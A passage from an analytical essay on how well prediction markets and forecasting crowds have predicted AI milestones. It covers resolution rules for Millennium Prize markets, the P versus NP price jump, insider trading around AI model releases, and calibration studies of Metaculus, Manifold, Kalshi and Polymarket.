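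Mayland's 2% forecast will score 0.0004 if LEAP resolves the question his way and 0.96 if it counts a verified proof. The median expert's 10% will score 0.01 or 0.81. Many of the panel's other low forecasters also cited the two-year rule, so the medians for 2027 and 2030 are partly forecasts of Clay's timetable, not just of AI's ability. Some of the apparent pessimism about AI may come from careful reading of the question's terms. The rule matters much less for 2040, for which the median expert still gave only 60%.

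The "independently" condition is harder to satisfy. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude to the right setting, after which it "far outpaced" him. A strict judge could therefore leave Metaculus' 2035 question open, even though AI supplied the decisive ideas. Manifold's market on who would prove the Riemann hypothesis will probably resolve to "Human-AI Collaboration", which traders had at 20%, rather than "AI Model", which they had at 3%. That market also requires publication in a prestigious journal.

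Kalshi's contract is the strictest. It requires an official award and excludes counterexamples and disproofs unless a market specifically allows them. OpenAI proved that smooth flow can break down, which sounds like a disproof. But Clay's official problem statement counts a proof of breakdown as a solution, so traders could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

Clay may also decide that AI changes who can win. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and the institute hadn't decided what to do about the Riemann proof, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. If Clay never awards the prize, every "Yes" bet on Kalshi could lose despite two verified proofs.

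### P versus NP at 50%

P versus NP, another of the prize problems, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, the real-money price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. These traders expected much more progress to follow, unlike the Hypermind forecasters after the MMLU results surprised them.

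The Riemann proof alone can't easily justify a rise of this size. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an event equals its old probability, multiplied by how likely the news would be if the event were coming, and divided by how likely the news was overall. Take a trader who gave P versus NP 5% and, like the superforecasters, gave another prize problem 10% by the end of 2026. Suppose that in a world where P versus NP falls before 2028, another problem would have had a 40% chance of falling by the end of 2026. The trader should then move to

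0.05 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 20%

To reach 50%, the 40% would have to be 100%. A trader who had thought the Riemann proof less likely than 10% could justify a larger change in their estimate, while someone who had expected the proof should hardly have changed theirs, as Mowshowitz points out.

Either of two other developments that week could reasonably have pushed the price above 20%. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that on Monday OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a mathematical problem that is related to P versus NP and that many computer scientists had thought well out of reach. Two days later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography, a field that depends heavily on problems being hard to solve. Some traders may also have known more than the public did.

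The old price may have been the larger mistake. Well-calibrated prices of 5% should later reach 50% at most one time in ten, because half of the events that reach 50% happen, and only 5% happen in total. One such jump is modest evidence that 5% was too low. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction but thought the price should have been higher before the Riemann proof.

He had no strong view of the new price for 2028 and considered the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. He objected most clearly to the shortest contract, which put the chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, 37 days away, at 16%. If the chance accumulated at a steady rate and reached 50% by the start of 2028, it would be about 6% for those 37 days. The other ten percentage points make sense only if a company already had a proof and was about to publish it. In early December, P versus NP was still open.

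## Markets on model releases and the problem of insiders

When the price of a contract on P versus NP jumped in November 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the buyers had reasoned well or had inside information. The same doubt arises more often in markets on when an AI company will release its next model or which company's model will rank first at a given time, because some employees know their company's plans before the public does. These markets don't cover new domains, but if they look accurate because insiders trade in them, people may put too much trust in prices on questions that nobody has inside information about.

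### Which model ranks first

Polymarket's contract for the end of 2025 paid out on the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on 31 December, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* A tie would have gone to the company first in alphabetical order. The end-of-2026 market stays open if the leaderboard is offline at the check time and resolves once the leaderboard is back, according to the rules in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

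Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that Arena's voters compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s such that model i beats model j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). On Arena's point scale, a model with a 10-point lead over another wins about 51.4% of the votes between them, so first place can depend on a difference that few users would notice. It can also change because a company releases a new model shortly before the ranking is checked.

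A Kalshi contract uses a different leaderboard, the average coding score on the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. In late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, and OpenAI had four of the top six places, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, but an eight-member panel's median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Seven of the eight panelists thought the market was most likely to shift because OpenAI hadn't yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under its Codex brand for programming. The disagreement was therefore partly about OpenAI's release schedule, which OpenAI's employees knew far better than the panel or the traders.

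The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a company that Kalshi hadn't listed, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. (Abacus.AI, which was unlisted, was in fifth place.) If the panel was right, the nine prices should have added up to about 90 cents, and rescaling them to 100% would have overstated every listed company's chances.

Traders who know about a launch in advance can profit even when the new model has little chance of ranking first. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that Meta's price in Polymarket's market on the best model of October 2026 rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after Meta introduced Muse Wonder. Someone who bought before the announcement and sold afterwards could have more than doubled their money, although traders still thought Meta would almost certainly lose to Google, which stood at 70%.

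### Release dates and deadline ladders

Traders in a release contract usually bet on whether a company will release a model by a certain date. Outsiders can look at the gaps between earlier releases and at the company's hints, but they can't see the tests the company uses to decide whether a model is ready. The day before its 2026 developer conference, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra from a planned October launch because the model had failed internal safety evaluations, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

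Some events surprise a company's employees too. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June 2026, and the company brought it back on 1 July.

Sites often list the same question with several deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set a deadline ladder and read it as one forecast of the date. Their main example is the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. A week earlier, Polymarket's contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders thus gave a strike a 75% chance by the end of the year, and a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming in the first week if it came by then. Someone who saw only the first price would have concluded that they thought a strike unlikely.

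The ladder did contain some information about timing. If traders had spread the 75% over the rest of the year at a constant daily rate, they would have put only about 3% on the first week.

Fan and colleagues applied this method to 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. They measured how much better the prices scored, on the logarithmic rule, than forecasts that lacked a given kind of information. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. Model launches are similar in that a small group picks the date and keeps it private. But almost everyone expects a leading company to release another model eventually, so traders in a release market are betting mainly on timing, which the prices in the conflict markets captured least well.

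### Trades before GPT-5.2 and a dismissal at OpenAI

In the week before 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. Polymarket's trades are public, but account owners are usually anonymous, so nobody has shown that these traders worked at OpenAI or knew anyone who did. People who examine winning accounts afterwards also tend to overlook those that made equally bold bets and lost.

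Services that look for insiders don't fully solve this problem. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that about 85% of the trades flagged by one such service, Polysights, won. Without the prices, that figure is little evidence that the traders were insiders, because contracts bought at 85 cents ought to win 85% of the time.

OpenAI has confirmed one case. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reports that the company dismissed an employee who, according to its internal investigation, had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. The news came out in late February 2026. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't connect the dismissal with the bets on GPT-5.2.

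According to the same reports, Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, flagged as suspicious 77 positions on OpenAI events, held by 60 accounts. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. A cluster of new accounts betting the same way just before an announcement deserves investigation, but it isn't proof of insider trading, because one outsider with a good rumour could have opened all 13.

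### The charges against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against a Google software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he used an internal Google tool to look up confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes this as the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that his lawyers have told the judge they are considering several defences against the novel charges.

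The charges concern Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025, not AI models. Dubach reports that the same account, AlphaRaccoon, had earlier made over $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini, so it is still only a suspicion that those trades used inside information.

One of the alleged bets in the case was on the singer d4vd, when the market put his chance of being the most-searched person near zero, according to Fortune (2026). Google's data already showed him near the top. According to the complaint, as quoted in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, only a limited number of employees could see the data. But a Google spokesperson told CBS News that the tool was open to all employees (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). If the spokesperson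 is right, the price stayed near zero even though many employees could have corrected it.

### How insiders moved a price in 2023

The price history of one 2023 Manifold market is easier to interpret because several traders admitted afterwards that they had inside information. On 20 May a user opened markets on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July, knowing that one was in preparation. Ten days later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies.

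The May market opened at 50%, and traders who had no reason to expect a statement quickly pushed it down to 10%. People who knew about the statement then bought "Yes" gradually, so that they could keep buying at a low price. A few agreed not to buy above 55%, and some filled the comments with jokes, which led other users to think the high price was a prank.

One of Manifold's top traders was 95% sure that someone had inside information. But the day before publication, this trader put the chance of a statement by the end of May at only 55%, and the chance by June or July at 90–95%. The insiders had been buying in all three markets, so the trader could tell from their trades that a statement was coming but not when, and lost a bet against a statement by the end of May.

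The price was still 59% on the morning of publication. A signatory who had been refreshing the web page saw the statement appear and bought until the price reached 92%, 24 minutes before the Center for AI Safety announced it on Twitter. Insider trading before publication had already improved the forecast considerably, since 59% has a Brier score of 0.17 and 10% has 0.81. But after more than a week of such trading, the price was still far below what the insiders' knowledge justified.

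The Center for AI Safety had asked the market's creator to delete it. The organisers were still collecting signatures and preparing for the press, and a leak could have spoiled the statement's launch. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. The creator tried hiding comments instead, which made other users more curious.

### Accurate prices and missing traders

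The usual defence of informed trading is that it makes prices more accurate. Markets are supposed to reward knowledge, and a reader who wants to know whether a model will come out on Thursday may not care how a trader found out. A study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that about 3% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), that study identified 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possibly trading on non-public information. Most of the informed accounts were therefore not suspected of being insiders.

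The objection is that insiders need someone to trade against. Suppose public evidence makes a contract worth 50 cents, and one trader in ten knows the outcome. The others buy and sell equally often. Then 55% of orders are purchases if the answer is "Yes", and 45% are if it is "No". A market maker who receives an order to buy should raise the probability of "Yes" to 55%, and must charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the market maker can pay a seller only 45 cents. If four traders in ten know the outcome, the prices become 70 and 30 cents.

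An outsider who has worked out that the true chance is 60% will buy at 55 cents but not at 70. At the higher price, the insiders have driven away someone with useful evidence, so the price is less accurate on days when no insider is trading. The economist Eric Zitzewitz, whom Dubach cites, argues that this loss of participation outweighs any gain in accuracy.

The data don't clearly support him. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found lower forecast errors in markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and attributes this to specialists who trade in niche markets. There may be a simpler explanation, because a market on a very unlikely event can have few traders and a small error even without specialists. The result also seems to conflict with Asterisk's finding that long-running markets with heavier trading were more accurate.

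Even an accurate market is harder to interpret when insiders may be trading. If the price of a release contract jumps from 20% to 50%, the buyer may have seen the launch plan, believed a rumour or copied another buyer. Dubach describes programs that automatically copy the trades of suspected insiders, so several purchases can result from one person's guess.

The columnist Matt Levine, in Dubach's account, argues that insider trading is more a form of theft than of unfairness. Traders are supposed to look for information that others lack, and a farmer may trade grain futures on his own view of the harvest. But an employee who bets on a launch date is using information that belongs to the company and breaking a promise to keep it private. A market that pays for this gives companies a reason to share their plans with fewer staff and say less to outsiders, which leaves honest forecasters with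 less information.

### The last day and the year before

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its markets were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. As Fan and colleagues point out, 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets resolve "No", so someone who always answered "No" would also look fairly accurate without ever predicting that something would happen.

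Among events that did happen, prices one day before the first public report stood at 50% or higher for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison. (Even a perfectly calibrated market gives 30% to many events that later happen, so the 56% isn't proof of bad forecasting.) Traders know the date of a central-bank decision in advance and can follow the bankers' speeches. Dubach cites a similar result from Federal Reserve economists and their co-authors, who found that the outcome Kalshi favoured for US interest rates on the day before each meeting had been right every time since 2022. But 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was about the same as that of a survey of professional forecasters.

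Insiders who know when a model will launch can make a release market very accurate in its final days without improving its earlier forecasts. Suppose a site runs a hundred year-long release contracts, half of which resolve "Yes". For the first 51 weeks nobody has any information about which ones will, so the prices stay at 50% and have a Brier score of 0.25. In the last week insiders move each price to 95% or 5%, always in the right direction, and the score falls to 0.0025. Someone who scores only the closing prices will conclude that the market is excellent, but its average score over the year is 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%.

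A year before a launch, the company usually hasn't fixed the date, so insiders may have nothing to leak. Even a few weeks ahead, an OpenAI employee who bet on an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra could have lost money when the company changed its plans. For a milestone in a new domain, insiders may have useful evidence about how strong an unreleased model is, but they can't know whether a system that doesn't exist yet will succeed. The only fair way to judge a market's price a year before its deadline is to check how accurate other markets' prices were a year before theirs. There are few such prices to check, because most of the markets Asterisk analyzed were much shorter.

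## Accuracy over many questions

Famous surprises are a biased sample of forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd gives 10% to each of a hundred AI milestones. About ten of them happen, and journalists write about those ten. Someone who reads only the articles will conclude that the crowd badly underestimates AI, although its probabilities were right. AlphaGo's victory, the Olympiad gold and the Riemann proof are all remembered partly because they were unexpected, so they can't show whether crowds underestimate AI in general. Judging that requires a whole set of questions, including those on which nothing happened.

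### Metaculus' record on AI

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found that the crowd, if anything, overestimated how many AI developments would happen by a given date. He used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Across 41 such questions, the forecasts added up to about 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The median deadline was short, at 77 days.

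The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what a calibrated crowd would have expected from those forecasts, so the score did not reveal the bias. The crowd did better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%, but that is a weak comparison because only 11 of the 41 developments happened. Giving every development the same probability, anywhere from 19% to 34%, would have beaten the crowd. Nobody knew the rate in advance, but "about a quarter" would have been a reasonable guess.

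Dillon also checked 16 questions with numerical answers. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, so the forecasters had no consistent lean in either direction. But they were far too sure of their numbers. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

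Metaculus (2023) then scored a larger set, in reply to an analysis that had called its AI forecasts close to chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207. For 88 numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, and the range of possible answers is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

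∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{answer ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{answer ≤ x} equals 1 if the answer is at most x and 0 otherwise, so this is the average Brier score over every question of the form "Is the answer at most x?" The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely. That baseline is easy to beat because the question writer picks the range, and a wide range includes many values that nobody expects, so trend extrapolation would have been a harder test.

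Metaculus argues that a score of 0.207 on AI questions is compatible with good forecasting. If every question had a true probability of 29% or 71%, even a perfect forecaster would expect a score of about 0.207. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The argument is sound, but such a weak test would also miss a good deal of miscalibration. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a community score of 0.126 over all subjects, which is about what a perfect forecaster would expect if every probability were about 15% or 85%. AI questions may therefore be harder than most, or the crowd may be worse at forecasting them, and an average score can't show which explanation is right.

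### Benchmarks too low, other measures too high

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) is more informative because it separates questions by what they measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, which Prieto compared with the site's weighted forecasts. There was no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though chance could explain the difference.

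This loosely matches the 2025 cases, in which forecasters underestimated AI's scores and overestimated its practical effects, but some of Prieto's measures have little to do with AI's effects. Several computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window depends on conference deadlines.

The weighted forecasts beat a uniform guess on about 70% of questions. Their average logarithmic score was 0.701, where zero matches a uniform guess and higher is better. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, so the prizes didn't bring accuracy up to the usual level. Some misses were large. When forecasters overestimated progress, the result was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

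| Study | AI questions | Crowd's score | Simple baseline | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | 41 yes-or-no | 0.203 (Brier) | 0.25 | Expected too many developments |
| Metaculus | 64 yes-or-no | 0.207 (Brier) | 0.25 | Not reported |
| Metaculus | 88 numerical | 0.096 (continuous) | 0.172 | Not reported |
| Prieto | 69, mostly numerical | 0.701 (log, higher is better) | 0 | Benchmarks too low, computing and papers too high |

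These studies all use questions from one site, and many of the same questions probably appear in more than one study, so the studies are not independent. They are also old. Most of Prieto's questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Planned Obsolescence argues that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The crowd's bias may have changed since then, but studies that score a comparable set of AI questions from 2024 onwards are hard to find.

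### Driverless cars and other non-events

Driverless cars are the best-known milestone that people expected too early. In early 2016, 198 Metaculus users gave a 35% chance to *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which resolved "No". The resulting Brier score of 0.12 is not a large error, but the forecast was four times as high as the 8.6% chance that XPT experts gave to AI winning an Olympiad gold medal, which it did.

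Forecasters expected at least one kind of self-driving car too late. Level 3 cars drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over, Level 4 cars need nobody within a limited area, and Level 5 cars can drive themselves anywhere. On Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, the median date for Level 3 was October 2022, with a 25% chance of arrival before August 2021. Level 3 arrived in April 2021. Level 4 had already arrived in October 2020, and Metaculus users later put the median for Level 5 at 2030.

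Traders have expected self-driving cars sooner. Prices on Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* at one point implied a 51% chance by 2027 and 65% by 2028. After the 2025 deadline passed without such a car, those prices were down to 9% and 16%. The earlier prices were also inconsistent, implying a lower chance by 2040 (87%) than by 2038 (88%). Only a few dozen people had traded on the question.

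Low forecasts have often been right. For example, Metaculus users gave AI a roughly 1% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025. With two years to go, a commenter on Manifold had put the chance of a similar event at about 5%. AI solved its first prize problem 14 months after the Metaculus deadline, so the later forecasts that missed concerned nearly the same achievement as the correct Metaculus forecast.

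Several low forecasts about cars were correct too:

- 1% for a fully autonomous Tesla by the end of 2021, on tdevassal (2021), in *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability*.
- 1% for an ordinary person getting a driverless taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour, on Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022).
- 1% for driverless cars on sale or for hire in Las Vegas by May 2024, on Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*. Amazon's Zoox opened a robotaxi service there in September 2025.

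These forecasts deserve only modest credit. The last two questions stayed open until their deadlines or the day before, when forecasters could see that nothing had happened. Four non-events are also too few to show whether 1% was the right probability. If each event had had a 5% chance, there would still have been an 81% chance that none happened.

### Predictions since the 1950s

Older collections of predictions give the impression that AI researchers always promise too much, because the only errors anyone could observe were predicted dates that were too early. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Fifteen of those dates had already passed. Since human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, nobody could yet show that any of the other dates was too late.

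Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is best known for finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. It reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. They agreed with Grace's correction.

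AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports differences between groups of predictors in a corrected breakdown. Of the predictions by people working specifically on general AI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small.

The collection was also not a representative sample of opinion. Muehlhauser (2016) found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

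Some early predictions were wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. But Muehlhauser thinks later writers have exaggerated the hype. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

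In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. The most common answer was therefore less optimistic than the field's famous quotations.

### Calibration by subject

Prediction markets have produced far more data, though little of it concerns AI. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and lead time, he fitted

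log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract ended and 1.32 more than a month before. A contract priced at 70 cents more than a month before its end therefore corresponds to a true probability of about 75%.

The average combines subjects with very different values of b. More than a month ahead, b was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. If a is zero, a price of 10 cents would imply a probability of about 2% in a sports market and 11% in an entertainment market. Le has no category for AI, and technology launches on Polymarket fall under "Other", so Le's results don't provide a specific correction for prices on AI milestones. There may be too few AI markets to calculate one. Of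 the 6,797 markets that Asterisk classed as potentially useful, only dozens tracked AI, and most of those were about which company would have the top model.

Good calibration across a whole site is also weak evidence of reliability in a new domain. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), which Hypermind itself published, reports average calibration errors of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. But 88% of the Kalshi markets in the comparison were priced between 45% and 50%, and most of these were short-term contracts designed to be close to coin flips. Hypermind's forecasters had also been far off on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

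The same report gives Brier scores for science, technology and health, using data from the independent site Brier.fyi. Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192, but these scores cover only about 28 and 37 markets, respectively, and the two sites asked different questions. Brier.fyi's maker wrote on Manifund that they had long been reluctant to publish overall scores by platform or category for that reason.

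*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on the same 64 questions and found Metaculus more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107, though its author hadn't chosen the questions at random. Part of the gap may come from Manifold's lean towards "Yes". According to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, prices there are about 8 percentage points too high early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. A general correction for that lean would have lowered Manifold's price for the Olympiad gold medal, making that forecast less accurate, since AI went on to win it.

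### What a hundred outcomes are worth

One advance in training can decide many AI questions at once, so the formula for shared error among forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), also applies to outcomes. If the outcomes of a hundred questions have a correlation of only 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The same correlation would weaken Dillon's main result considerably, because the chance of 11 or fewer developments occurring if the crowd were calibrated would rise from one in 40 to about one in six. Dillon called the evidence weak because of such correlation.

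Question writers introduce another bias, and its direction is hard to guess. They prefer questions whose answers seem uncertain, and they can't ask about a breakthrough nobody has imagined, so some of the biggest underestimates are never recorded. But exciting questions about new developments often resolve "No", sometimes for mundane reasons. Dillon found cases where a score had hardly improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it, and one where a system met the technical requirements but nobody had submitted the result to a journal.

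Questions about distant dates are also hard to score early, because the soonest events resolve first, which can make forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Of 41 Metaculus questions asking when something would happen, seven had resolved by 2021, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. But the crowd had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Its probabilities implied at least 5.75 resolutions among those 11, and only four resolved. Commenters suggested that a fifth should perhaps have counted, which would remove most of the gap.

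### Tests of possible remedies

Giving more weight to users with good records seems to help on yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus found that its weighted and extremized forecast cut the Brier score from 0.207 to 0.182, a 12% improvement, compared with about 4% over all subjects. On numerical questions, the same adjustments made the score 7% worse, raising it from 0.096 to 0.103. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and extremizing made this worse. Since Metaculus applies both adjustments at once, these results don't show how much the weighting would help alone.

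Small, selected groups also look promising. In an earlier tournament, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts had an average log score of 1.766 on numerical questions, far above the 0.701 in the tournament that Prieto studied. But the earlier score comes from only 11 questions, which were different and may have been easier. In the later tournament, questions with more forecasters did not have better scores. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and in crowds that large, adding people helps little because they share errors. Choosing the ten best bots instead of all 274 made a much larger difference in Metaculus' 2026 tournament.

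Recalibration estimates a and b in Le's formula from past results and uses them to adjust new forecasts. It improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In a new domain, it can easily make forecasts worse. Applying the average b of 1.32 from Kalshi's long-range markets would have lowered the superforecasters' 10% forecast for another prize problem in 2026 to about 5% and worsened their Brier score from 0.81 to 0.90.

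Setting a minimum probability is a safer adjustment. The same review found that, among the winning bots, limits on extreme probabilities were the feature that most distinguished the better ones. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% improves the expected log score if such events happen more than about 1 time in 160.

Showing forecasters trend data might improve their accuracy, but controlled tests of this on AI questions are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Dillon's set, only two numerical answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution. Both were counts of research papers, which he thought people could forecast by extending a trend. In Prieto's larger set, however, forecasters overestimated such counts. A chart can also mislead, as the outdated revenue figure did in AI Digest's survey. A forecasting platform could easily test the idea by showing past data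 to a random half of its users.
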